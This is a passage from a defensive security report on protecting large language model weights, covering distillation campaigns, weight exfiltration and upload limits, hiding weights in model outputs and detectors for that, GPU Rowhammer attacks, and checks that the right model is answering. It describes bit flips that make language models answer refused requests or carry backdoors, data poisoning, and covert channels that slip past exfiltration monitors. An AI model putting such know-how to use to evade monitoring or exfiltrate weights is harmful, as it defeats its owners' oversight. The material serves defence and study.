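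Each of these defences also limits honest users. For example, developers use logit bias to keep answers within a fixed format, and a list of forbidden tokens can replace only some of its uses. A provider can allow logit bias and log-probabilities but not both in the same request, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. Adding noise to the scores also hinders the attack but can make the scores less useful.

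A model that hides its log-probabilities but still accepts a logit bias can leak its scores. Carlini and colleagues could recover each score in about 3.7 queries by watching which token the model chose as they changed the bias. Chen and Gong (2026) showed in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* that the rounding when a computer adds a bias to a score reveals the score's absolute size as well as its distance from the others. They recovered a small model's output layer, again in an unknown coordinate system, from the chosen tokens alone. Their method for recovering scores also worked on vLLM, so an owner who serves a model with vLLM should block logit bias unless customers need it.

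Other methods produce rougher estimates from ordinary access:

- Without logit bias, and with less access to probabilities than earlier methods needed, *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* estimated a model's hidden size, depth and parameter count together.
- With text alone, Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, calculated a minimum size from how well a model continues famous texts. Larger models can memorise more of them.
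- *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates parameter counts from how many facts a model knows. It notes that estimates based on a service's speed and prices can be wrong by a factor of two or more.
- LLMmap, which *From Models to Services* (2026) describes, distinguished 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy after eight exchanges, even when it did not know the system instructions.

An owner should therefore assume that competitors can find out roughly how large its model is. None of these four methods recovers any weights.

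### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on answers from another, the teacher. This requires no flaw in the interface, because the teacher's good answers also work well as training examples. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. The practice is disputed when a company distils a competitor's model in breach of the competitor's terms of service.

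In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The companies mainly targeted Claude's skills in reasoning, coding and using tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

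Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests. Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, evidence from industry partners. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. OpenAI and Google reported similar attempts that month. According to Lawfare, a publication on national security and law, Google described an attempt that used 100,000 queries to Gemini.

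In September, three US security agencies made a broader accusation in a joint advisory on distillation. The NSA, CISA and the FBI (2026) say that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

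The agencies base that last judgement on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale shows how much effort the companies put in, but not how much of their models' ability came from the campaigns. The advisory also says DeepSeek collected data between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the models it lists include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later, in August and September 2025.

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) presents the opposing view. This Reuters investigation, based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, confirms that distillation of American models is widespread in China, but says the practice is legal, is common elsewhere and cannot reproduce a leading model's full abilities. In July talks with the United States, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique. A US official said Washington considers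 industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Developers can use a fairly small number of one model's answers to train another. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them to make 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used these to train an Alibaba model with 72 billion parameters.

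There is strong evidence that companies collected answers on a large scale, but nobody has published a measurement of how much those answers contributed to the resulting models' abilities. To measure that, a developer would have to train the same model with and without the collected answers. Either way, a competitor can copy some of a model's valuable skills without stealing its weights.

### Defences against distillation and their cost to honest users

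| Defence | How distillers get around it | What honest users lose |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limits | Spreading requests over thousands of accounts | Heavy users and automated agents have to wait or pay more |
| Account checks | Resellers, shared subscriptions, other cloud platforms | Privacy, and time spent proving who they are |
| Hidden reasoning | Asking the model to reconstruct its reasoning | The chance to see how the model reached an answer |
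| Altered outputs | Testing the quality of the answers | Accurate answers, if the provider suspects them by mistake |

Rate limits would have done little against the campaigns Anthropic described. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts average about 670 per account, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks. Limits work better when the provider can link accounts. Anthropic noticed shared payment methods, synchronised timing and tens of thousands of similar prompts about the same narrow skills.

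Account checks make new accounts harder to open. Anthropic tightened them for education, security research and start-ups, the routes fraudsters used most. The agencies also advise providers to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance. A genuine start-up might do the same on launch day, so this should prompt a review rather than an automatic ban.

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text is especially good for training other models. A provider can hide it or show only a summary. But DeepSeek asked Claude to explain, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer. Such explanations may be useful for training even if they differ from the model's actual reasoning.

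The agencies' most contentious advice is to "subtly alter responses" for suspected distillers. Suppose a service has one million honest customers and 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and its detector catches 90% of the fraudulent accounts while wrongly flagging 1% of honest customers. It would flag 21,600 fraudulent accounts and 10,000 honest ones, so nearly a third of the accounts receiving worse answers would belong to honest customers. Those customers may never find out, whereas they could complain if their accounts were blocked. The agencies also say that distillers already test for such countermeasures. Blocking accounts is therefore the better response in most cases, even though the distiller then knows that the provider has noticed.

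All these defences require someone to watch the requests, which the owner usually cannot do when the model runs on a customer's premises. The owner can build a rate limit into the approved serving software and forbid distillation in the licence, but is unlikely to detect a customer who stays under the limit and trains a rival model on the answers.

### Copying the weight file

Stealing a model's weights gives the thief the original model, whereas distillation produces only an imitation. An attacker who takes over the serving software can read the weights even inside a trusted execution environment, but still has to send a very large file out of the data center. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the policy institute IAPS, lists three ways to do this: the main network, the separate network that administrators use to manage the machines, and covert channels.

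The minimum time to send a file is its size divided by the speed of the connection. One terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits, so sending it takes at least 8,000 seconds (about 2.2 hours) at 1 gigabit (10⁹ bits) per second, or 800,000 seconds (about nine days) at 10 megabits per second.

Compression shortens these times. A thief can compress the weights much further than a company that has to keep its model fast and accurate for everyday use, then repair the damage later with extra training. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) reduced a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 1.15 bits per weight. After retraining on one billion tokens, about 0.01% of the model's original training text, its accuracy on a general-knowledge test was only 1.6% lower.

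They call this 16-fold compression, relative to a model stored at 16 bits per weight. The one-terabyte model already uses 8 bits per weight, so the same method would make it about seven times smaller. The researchers also suggest that larger models might shrink to 0.1 bits per weight, based on how closely the rebuilt weights of a 70-billion-parameter model matched the originals. They did not show that the rebuilt model still worked, so the last column of this table is a possible worst case.

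| Outgoing speed | Full file (1 terabyte) | 1.15 bits per weight (144 gigabytes) | 0.1 bits per weight (12.5 gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | 80 seconds | 12 seconds | 1 second |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 19 minutes | 100 seconds |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 32 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 13 days | 28 hours |

Brown and colleagues also tested forensic watermarks, small changes to the weights that identify a stolen copy. These take few resources and survive reasonably well, but they only help an owner trace a theft afterwards.

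### Limits on outgoing traffic

*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Greenblatt, 2024) proposes capping the total amount of data that can leave the servers. If the cap is low enough, even an attacker who fully controls the servers cannot get the weights out quickly. This gives the owner time to notice the theft, but a delay of nine days, for example, helps only if somebody investigates within that time.

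Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which the company introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. These controls slow outgoing traffic and can block a suspicious transfer. Anthropic gives no figure for the limit, and it had not yet reached its stated goal of making theft very difficult to complete before anyone detects it. RAND calls for hardware-enforced limits at SL4.

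The limit has to leave room for customers' answers. If the server in the running example handles 160 conversations at once and writes 50 tokens per second in each, at about four bytes per token, it sends 32,000 bytes, or about 0.26 megabits, per second. A limit of 1 megabit per second would leave room for busy periods, and sending out the full file would take 93 days. Streaming services wrap each piece of text in extra data, which could use up that room, but the owner can add the wrapping on another machine outside the limit. Images, audio and video need a far higher limit than text. If the limit is too tight for a sudden rise in demand, customers have to wait.

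Large services are harder to protect because they send much more text and keep many copies of the same weights. If an owner limits each of 100 servers to 1 megabit per second, an attacker who controls all of them can send a different hundredth of the weights from each and steal a one-terabyte model in 22 hours instead of 93 days. The owner therefore also needs to limit total traffic. In *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) roughly estimate that OpenAI produces one terabyte of text a day. A total limit that allowed this much would protect a one-terabyte model for only about a day.

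One proposal is to compress customers' answers before they reach the limit on outgoing traffic and expand them on the other side. Compressing chat text with a language model reduced it to 18% of its size, and versions of the model adapted to particular subjects reduced it to 9%. The owner could then lower the limit enough that stealing the weights would take about five or ten days instead of one. This would require extra computing power on the servers, and the thief could still compress the weights too.

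An owner can also inspect the traffic and block anything that isn't a normal answer. The attacker then has to hide the weights inside answers sent to accounts it controls. Brown and colleagues calculate the time as:

days = size of the file ÷ (data per account per day × number of accounts × share of the data that can hide weights)

Suppose the attacker has 20,000 accounts, the same number as in the reseller's network that Anthropic found, and each receives ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes. If a tenth of that text could hide weights, the attacker would collect 60 megabytes of them a day. At that rate, the full file would take about 46 years to collect, and the 144-gigabyte version would take more than six.

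An attacker can hide data in a model's output by choosing between words that are almost equally likely. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, propose running the same prompts on a trusted second server, with the same random numbers, and looking for words that the model should not have chosen. They estimate that this check would increase the time needed to steal a one-terabyte model from about one day to more than 200.

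Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, set that detector to raise an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous. The detector gave false alarms on nearly all honest traffic and missed attackers who did not know the random numbers. Their own method, which combines weak evidence from many answers, caught those attackers after a median of 6 to 14 answers, depending on the model, and raised no false alarms in the test.

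An attacker who knows the random numbers is harder to detect. On one model, such an attacker sent about 0.03 bits per token over 250 answers without detection. At that rate, sending a 256-bit encryption key takes about 8,400 tokens, which one account could receive in less than three minutes. Limits on outgoing traffic cannot protect such a small secret, so the owner should erase the decryption key from the server's memory as soon as the weights have loaded.

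For the one-terabyte model, the owner should set the limit on the network outside the virtual machine, where an attacker who has taken over the serving software can't change it. The limit also has to cover the routes to cloud storage and the management network, or the attacker could use those instead. A dishonest administrator at the cloud company could remove the limit, but confidential computing prevents that administrator from reading the weights. A thief would therefore need both control of the serving software and help from inside the cloud company. On a customer's premises, the customer controls the network, so a traffic limit protects the weights only against outsiders.

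## Keeping the weights in memory unaltered

An attacker who cannot copy a model may still be able to damage it. Changing a single bit in certain weights can be enough, and another program on the same GPU or a faulty chip can cause the change. Checking the weights against signed hashes when they are loaded cannot catch later changes in memory.

### Why one bit matters

Many models store each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number. One bit holds the sign, five hold an exponent e, and ten hold a fraction f between 0 and 1,023. For ordinary values, the number is:

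±2^(e − 15) × (1 + f/1,024)

For a weight of 0.5, e is 14 (01110 in binary) and f is 0. Flipping the top exponent bit changes e to 30 (11110), so the weight becomes 2¹⁵ = 32,768. Flipping the lowest fraction bit instead changes the weight only to about 0.5005.

A layer of the model multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the products. If one product is tens of thousands of times too large, it dominates the sum, and every later layer computes from a meaningless number.

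The one-terabyte model uses eight bits per weight. In a common 8-bit format with four exponent bits, the same flip turns 0.5 into 128, which is less extreme but still far too large. Models in this form also store scale factors, each of which multiplies a whole block of weights, so a flip in one damages the entire block.

### Rowhammer and what the attacker must share

A memory chip stores bits as electric charges in cells arranged in rows. Each time the chip opens a row to read it, the neighbouring rows lose a little charge. The chip normally refreshes the charge before any bits change. In GDDR6, a type of memory used on many workstation GPUs, it does this at least every 32 milliseconds. In a Rowhammer attack, a program opens the same row so often between refreshes that a bit in a neighbouring row flips.

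Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to flip bits in the memory of a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX A6000, by repeatedly opening nearby rows. The card's memory has a defence that detects heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours early. But it could track only 16 rows in each bank, a section of the chip, so the researchers used decoy rows to exceed that limit. They then had to open one row about 12,300 times to flip a bit.

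The attacker needs only permission to run ordinary programs on the GPU, but its data must be in the same memory bank as the victim's, in nearby rows. In the *GPUHammer* test, the attacker and victim shared one GPU through time-slicing. The attacker found a weak cell in its own memory and released that memory, and the victim's program then stored weights there. This worked because both used a memory manager that immediately reuses released memory. The attack also required the GPU's error-correcting code (ECC), extra stored bits that let memory detect and repair errors, to be off.

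### From eight flips to control of the host

The researchers found eight bit flips after hammering four memory banks for 30 hours each. They used these flips to attack five image classifiers with 16-bit weights, moving the victim's data up to 50 times to hit different weights, and reported the worst result. A single flip in a top exponent bit cut one classifier's accuracy from 80% to less than 0.1%. Flips in fraction bits lowered accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. On average, eight attempts were enough to eliminate more than 99% of a model's accuracy.

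An owner would soon notice a classifier that is always wrong. Three attacks published in 2026 are more dangerous because they target the GPU's page tables, which record where each program's data is in memory. If a bit flip makes one of the attacker's entries point to another page table, the attacker can edit that table and then read or write anything in GPU memory.

*GDDRHammer*, by Hu, Brown and colleagues, also showed that the weakness is common. Of the 17 A6000s tested, 16 had bit flips, ranging from 233 to 4,051 per gigabyte. *GeForge*, by Wan, extended the attack to another card, the RTX 3060, and found 1,171 bit flips, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*.

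Both attacks went on to reach the host computer's memory. GDDRHammer took 63 seconds on average, once the researchers had found suitable weak cells. But both attacks needed the host's IOMMU to be off. The IOMMU is hardware that limits which parts of the host's memory a device can reach, and according to Schneier on Security, it is off by default in the computer's startup settings.

In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) took control of the host with the IOMMU on. NVIDIA's driver, which runs on the host with high privileges, accepted certain messages from the GPU without checking them. The researchers altered a message so that the driver overwrote its own data, and used this to gain full administrator rights (root). They found dozens of places where the driver made no such check.

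An owner who rents a whole server is not entirely safe from Rowhammer, because an intruder who takes over one minor program that can use the GPU may be able to take over the operating system too. *GPUBreach* lists the effect of confidential computing on its attack as unknown.

### What ECC stops

NVIDIA recommended error-correcting code (ECC) memory as the main defence, and it was enough against all these attacks. On the A6000, ECC adds one byte of check bits to every 16 bytes of data. It can correct one flipped bit in that group and detect two. Three flips can look like a single error, which the GPU then tries to correct by flipping a fourth bit that was right.

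In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) produced enough bit flips to make such combinations likely. They found a way to open the target row far more often than the decoys without triggering the memory's built-in defence. NVIDIA had asked them to keep the results secret until 25 August 2026.

| Attack | Cards with flips | Flips per gigabyte, ECC off | Control of the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | A6000 | 16 | Not attempted |
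| GeForge | A6000, RTX 3060 | 18 on the A6000 | With ECC and IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach | A6000 | 45 | With ECC off, IOMMU on or off |
| GDDRHammer | 16 of 17 A6000s | 233 to 4,051 | With ECC and IOMMU off |
| GPUThor | A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | 72,000 to 377,000 | With ECC on or off |

With ECC off, a complete GPUThor attack took about a minute on each of the four cards. The older GPUHammer method needed almost 22 hours on the A6000.

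The researchers could turn ECC on only for their own A6000, because the cloud company that supplied the other cards did not offer the option. They hammered four memory banks for about a day each and caused 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct. That is about one an hour, although the news site CyberInsider reported one every two hours. Each error stops every program on the GPU until someone resets it. If recovery takes 18 minutes, as one study of cloud GPUs found, an attacker could keep the machine out of service for about 5.5 hours a day.

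The researchers also took full control of the host with ECC on, in two ways:

- They found one triple error that ECC mistook for a single error. The program kept running on corrupted data, so they could use the GPUBreach method even with the IOMMU on.
- Of the 94 detected errors, 26 were in useful positions. The GPU keeps running for about 10 milliseconds after it detects such an error, which was long enough to change the attacker's privileges on the host. This worked only with the IOMMU off, and the researchers assumed that the attacker had already learned a particular memory address by other means.

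Both results come from a single card, and the more powerful one depends on a single error. They prove that ECC can fail but don't establish how often an attacker would succeed on other cards. With ECC on, however, preparing the attack took four days instead of about a minute, and careless attempts would have crashed the GPU. An owner should therefore keep ECC on but not rely on it alone.

### Which cards resisted

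| Cards | Memory | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000, RTX 3060 | GDDR6 | Flips |
| RTX 3080 for laptops | GDDR6 | None with GPUHammer or GPUThor |
| A10 | GDDR6 | None with GPUThor |
| L4, L40 and RTX workstation cards of the Ada generation | GDDR6, though Hu and colleagues list their Ada cards as GDDR6X | None with GPUThor or, on eight RTX 6000s, GDDRHammer |
| RTX 4090 | GDDR6X | None with GPUThor |
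| A30, A100 | HBM2, HBM2e | None with GPUThor on the A30 or GPUHammer on the A100 |

The type of memory does not settle the question, since some GDDR6 cards resisted. An auditor should check the exact card.

A card that resists today's attacks may not resist a better one. *GPUThor* reports that the older GPUHammer method caused 22 bit flips on an A6000, while the paper's own method caused 57,247 on the same card.

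The B200s in the running example use HBM3e, a stacked memory. *GPUHammer*, *GDDRHammer* and *GPUThor* report no tests of it. HBM3e has error correction built into its chips, which makes an attack harder. But *GPUHammer* notes that laboratory equipment has flipped bits in HBM2, an earlier version, after opening a row about 20,000 times. NVIDIA's security notice says that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs may be affected. Rowhammer is therefore a plausible risk to the one-terabyte model, though nobody has yet demonstrated it on this hardware.

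### Quieter changes to the model

An attacker may prefer to alter the weights so that the model still seems to work. *GPUThor* cites two studies from 2025 on such changes. In one, at most 25 chosen bit flips made language models answer requests they had been trained to refuse. In the other, one bit flip planted a backdoor in a neural network, so that it misbehaves only when its input contains the attacker's chosen trigger.

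An attacker normally needs a copy of the weights to choose which bits to flip. Getting one is easy for a public model, realistic for a lightly adjusted version of one, and hard for a secret proprietary model. The attacker also needs weak memory cells in exactly the right places. At GPUThor's highest rate, about one bit in 23,000 can flip. An attacker can move the victim's data until one particular weight lands on a weak cell, but doing this for 25 weights at once is much harder.

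Control of the page tables removes both obstacles, because the attacker can read the weights, work out which bits to change and write the new values directly. Lin and colleagues used GPUBreach to leak a language model's weights from GPU memory, but they did not plant a backdoor. An attacker with this access can steal the model as well as sabotage it.

The same access lets an attacker change the code instead of the weights. *GPUBreach* reports an attack that altered a single instruction in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic, while it was in GPU memory. The accuracy of all five image classifiers tested fell from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%, while their running time changed by less than 7%. Checking the weights would not have revealed the change. Users normally cannot inspect the code in GPU memory, which makes this kind of tampering hard to trace.

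Someone could also alter a library before the owner builds the software image. Attestation would not detect this, because the owner would have approved the altered version. The owner therefore needs to check each library's signature and origin before approving an image, and to look for unexpected changes in each new version.

Altered firmware can survive a reinstallation of the operating system. Attestation can detect it, but only when the machine next produces a report. An administrator may also be able to tamper with a card's maintenance data. In its ECC tests, *GPUThor* rewrote the A6000's InfoROM, a small store of settings and error records, to stop the card from retiring damaged rows. A clean error history on the card therefore does not prove to the owner that a dishonest operator has not tampered with the card.

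### Faults without an attacker

Chips can also produce errors when no one is attacking them. A weak memory cell, a stray particle or a defect in an arithmetic circuit can produce a wrong number without any error message. Engineers call this silent data corruption.

A wrong weight in memory affects every answer that uses it until someone reloads the model. A defective arithmetic circuit may fail only for certain numbers or at certain temperatures, and ECC on the memory can't detect these faults because the weights remain correct. If the owner splits each layer of the one-terabyte model across eight GPUs, a defect in one of them can affect any customer's answer.

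Even rare defects matter to a large service. If one GPU in 1,000 has such a defect, an eight-GPU server has a 0.8% chance of containing at least one defective GPU, while a service with 100 of these servers has a 55% chance.

ECC works better against accidental bit flips than against Rowhammer because accidental flips are usually too scattered for two to fall in the same 16 bytes. NVIDIA's GPUs also replace a row of memory after an error that ECC can't correct. The A6000 has eight spare rows in each bank, and after a ninth such error it marks itself as eligible for replacement. GPUThor caused this within 18 hours, so an attacker could use up an operator's supply of healthy cards. A dishonest owner could also use the attack to get a free replacement under warranty.

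### Comparing the defences

| Defence | Cost | What it covers | How soon it notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECC | 3% to 10% slower and about 6% less memory on an A6000 | Most memory errors | When the GPU reads the data; possibly never for three or more flips |
| Unshared GPUs | Idle capacity | Hammering by other tenants | Prevents the attack but detects nothing |
| Checksums of the weights every ten minutes | Roughly 0.1% of GPU time (estimate) | Lasting changes to the weights | Five minutes on average, ten at most |
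| Test prompts every hour | Roughly 0.1% of capacity (estimate) | Damage that affects ordinary answers, including altered code and faulty arithmetic | Within an hour if the damage is widespread; possibly never for a backdoor |
| Hardware screening | Hours or days out of service | Faulty or unusually weak cards | Before use, then at each repeat |
| Attestation | A check at each start | Unapproved firmware and software | At the next check |

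The ECC overheads in the table come from *GPUHammer*. *GPUBreach* found two cloud companies that rented out workstation GPUs with ECC off by default, probably because of these overheads. An owner should check the ECC setting on the actual machine and ask the operator to turn on the IOMMU, which blocks GDDRHammer, GeForge and one of GPUThor's two routes to the host.

An operator can also watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, which may reveal a hammering attack before it succeeds. But the A6000's error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and ordinary programs can read it, which helps an attacker find weak cells. The operator should therefore send alerts early and restrict access to the counter where possible.

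If a GPU is not shared, no other tenant can place data next to the victim's. NVIDIA's hardware partitions (MIG) should also prevent this, according to *GPUHammer*, because they give tenants separate memory channels. It is unknown whether a tenant inside a partition could still attack the GPU's page tables.

A checksum is a short value calculated from all the weights. The owner compares it with the checksum of the original file. An older A100 GPU reads its memory at about 2 terabytes per second, so reading the 125 gigabytes on each GPU would take 0.06 seconds even at that speed. If the calculation takes ten times as long as the reading, a check every ten minutes uses about 0.1% of the GPU's time. Lin and colleagues say in *GPUBreach* that integrity checks easily detect altered weights.

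An attacker who controls the whole GPU could restore the weights just before each check or change the checking program. The owner can make this harder by running checks at unpredictable times, keeping the expected values on another machine and including a fresh secret number in each calculation. A simple checksum is enough for accidental faults. If a check fails, the server should stop answering, reload the signed weights and record which GPU was involved. A second failure on the same GPU is a good reason to replace it.

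Test prompts with known answers cover the code and arithmetic as well as the weights. If damage affects a fraction p of answers, the chance that n independent prompts reveal it is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 300 prompts, the owner has a 95% chance of detecting damage that affects 1% of answers. At 100 tokens per answer, the test requires 30,000 tokens, which the server in the running example can produce in about four seconds. Rounding can vary slightly between batches, so the owner should compare the model's scores within a small tolerance rather than require identical text.

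The formula also shows why test prompts are unlikely to detect a backdoor. If the backdoor responds only to a secret phrase, p is practically zero for every prompt the owner is likely to try. Checksums are the better defence if the attacker changed the weights and not the code.

Screening a GPU before use means running long calculations with known results and testing its memory for errors. This finds defective chips, but can't show that a card is safe from Rowhammer. The *GPUThor* tests took a day per bank, and an A6000 has 384 banks, so testing a whole card one bank at a time would take more than a year. Results from one card are also a poor guide to another, as the variation among Hu and colleagues' 17 A6000s shows.

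Only new hardware can remove the underlying weakness. *GPUThor* suggests stronger ECC, memory that counts how often each row is opened, and cryptographic checks on stored data. Stronger ECC would use more memory and bandwidth, and nobody has yet measured the GPU slowdown from many of the proposed Rowhammer defences.

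## Checking that the right model is answering

Checksums can show that the weights in memory are intact, but only to someone who can run programs on the server. A customer sees only the returned text, and an owner whose model runs at a third-party provider may not see much more. Both may want evidence that the agreed model produced that text. The evidence they can get depends largely on whether they have a copy of the weights.

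### Why something else might be answering

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives two examples. A routing service may secretly use a cheaper model, or an attacker may tamper with the answer on its way to the user. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, lists other ways in which a provider could save money:

- storing the weights or the KV cache in fewer bits than it advertised
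- skipping some of the model's layers
- dropping the earlier part of a long conversation
- changing the system instructions or cutting the time the model spends reasoning
- letting a small model draft the answer without having the large one check the draft
- returning a stored answer to a similar earlier request.

Some of these changes are normal engineering if the customer has agreed to them. The contract should therefore state the model version, the number format and the longest conversation the service will process in full, so that both sides can tell what counts as a substitution.

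An honest provider can also serve a degraded model by accident. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three overlapping faults in its Claude service. From 5 August, a routing error initially sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. A routine change on 29 August made this worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of requests. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

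On 25 August, a misconfiguration on the company's TPU servers began making unsuitable tokens likely, so Thai characters could appear in an English answer. The remaining fault was in the code that chooses each token. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so they could produce different results for which token was most likely, and the code sometimes dropped that token altogether. Engineers had worked around this in December 2024. When they replaced the workaround in late August 2025, they exposed a deeper compiler bug that produced wrong results only for certain batch sizes.

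Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the stored weights were wrong, so they would probably have passed a checksum. Attestation would also have accepted the software, because Anthropic had deployed it deliberately. Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and the company's privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic needed weeks to find these faults, so a customer is unlikely to identify one by reading answers.

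Banerjee and Aarne (2026) discuss deliberate changes to models in *AI Integrity*. They distinguish sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker, for example through a backdoor. They consider poisoned training data the main route for both and give other routes lower priority. In one experiment they cite, 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion parameters.

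Identity checks can only detect changes made after the owner approved the model, so a model poisoned in training would pass them all. Finding the poisoning requires auditing the training data and the model's behaviour.

### Why identical text is too strict a test

Comparing a provider's answer with a trusted copy's answer to the same prompt does not reliably show whether the provider is running the right model. Models normally pick each token at random, favouring those with higher scores, so even one machine gives different answers to the same prompt.

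Even with the randomness turned off, the same model can give different outputs for the same input, because the result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of the additions. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the numbers near 100,000,000 that a computer can store are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000 again. Subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0. If the computer subtracts first and then adds 1, it gets 1.

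A GPU splits a long sum among many units and combines their results. The grouping can change with the chip, the software and the number of requests in the batch, so one customer's request can alter the last digits of the token scores computed for another. This usually has no visible effect, but when two tokens have almost the same score, it can change which one the model picks. Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable* that one changed token changes everything after it.

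If rounding changes the choice once in every 1,000 tokens, the chance that a 1,000-token answer from the right model differs from the trusted copy's is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A provider could force its GPUs to add numbers in a fixed order, but this is slow. Song reports that one library for reproducible results slows 32-bit inference on a single GPU by 58% to 98%. Most checking methods therefore tolerate small differences.

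### Statistical tests on answers

A customer without the weights can collect many answers and test whether they follow the expected pattern. Gao, Liang and Guestrin introduced an early version of this test, Model Equality Testing, in 2024. It compares a set of answers from the provider with a set from a trusted reference and estimates whether both could have come from the same model. According to Song, later work found that such tests fail when the provider substitutes another model in 20% of answers or fewer, because the genuine answers make the substituted ones hard to detect.

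*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a test for models whose weights are public. For example, an auditor could generate 99 answers to a prompt with its own copy of the model, score them, and see where the provider's answer ranks among them. If the provider runs the same model, every position from 1 to 100 is equally likely. Over many prompts, a cluster of answers near one end suggests a different model. The requests must be few and look ordinary, because a provider that recognises an audit can send those requests to the genuine model.

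False alarms are a serious problem because honest providers configure the same model differently. *AgentProv* (2026) found that system instructions added by providers can make text-based tests wrongly report a substitution. Instead, it tests which tools a model chooses in prepared situations, and it detected the substitute in all 630 pairs of models it examined. This method suits agents but not services that only return text.

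To allow for differences in settings, *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual answers that would be unusual for the claimed model at any temperature, the setting that controls randomness. It sets its alarm threshold using many legitimate configurations. The study covered 143,955 answers from 26 honest services and six substitute models. Other tests, once adjusted to accept the same range of honest settings, could not detect 10% substitution from 200 requests.

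A company that forwards requests can also switch models partway through a conversation. The new model then tends to continue in the style of the earlier answers, which makes it harder to identify. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) tested two remedies:

- Asking the model for random numbers and comparing the results with the official service detected 89% to 100% of disguised substitutes. The company in the middle can see these unusual requests, however, and could treat them differently.
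- A test called LINEUP gives the official model the same conversation and checks whether the suspect answer ranks as typical. It detected 81% of substitutes for closed models without sending the company any unusual requests. It also wrongly flagged 5.6% of honest conversations.

At that error rate, an auditor who tested 100 honest conversations would expect to wrongly flag five or six, so a single positive result justifies investigating but doesn't prove fraud.

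### Recomputing answers with a tolerance

An owner with the weights can get much stronger evidence by running the prompt and the finished answer through a trusted copy of the model in one prefill pass, then comparing its internal numbers at each token with those from the original machine. Both machines process the same text, so a rounding difference cannot lead them to different tokens. The prefill pass is also much faster than generating the answer.

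*TOPLOC*, a method from 2025, has the provider keep a compact record of the largest values in the hidden vector that the model uses to calculate its token scores. For Llama 3.1 8B, the full vectors for 32 tokens take about 262 kilobytes. The record for the same tokens takes 258 bytes, so a 1,000-token answer needs about 8 kilobytes. In tests on several types of GPU, the method detected every change of model, prompt or number format and raised no false alarms.

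A dishonest provider could still generate the answer with a cheaper model, then run the genuine model on that text to produce the record. The record would match because the genuine model did process the text. Song calls this "laundering". For the same reason, a record of hidden vectors would probably have missed Anthropic's faulty token selection, since the error came after the model had calculated them.

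*DiFR* (2025) closes much of this gap by checking the choice of tokens. The provider and the checker agree on the random numbers in advance, so the checker can predict nearly every token. Rinberg and colleagues used the same idea to look for stolen weights hidden in answers. According to Song, *DiFR* rates an answer from a 4-bit version of a model as more suspicious than an honest one over 99.9% of the time.

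Both methods require the checker to have the weights and the customer's text. An owner therefore needs customers' permission to check real conversations, and cannot check those of customers who were promised zero data retention. It can instead send its own prompts from accounts that the provider cannot easily distinguish from ordinary ones.

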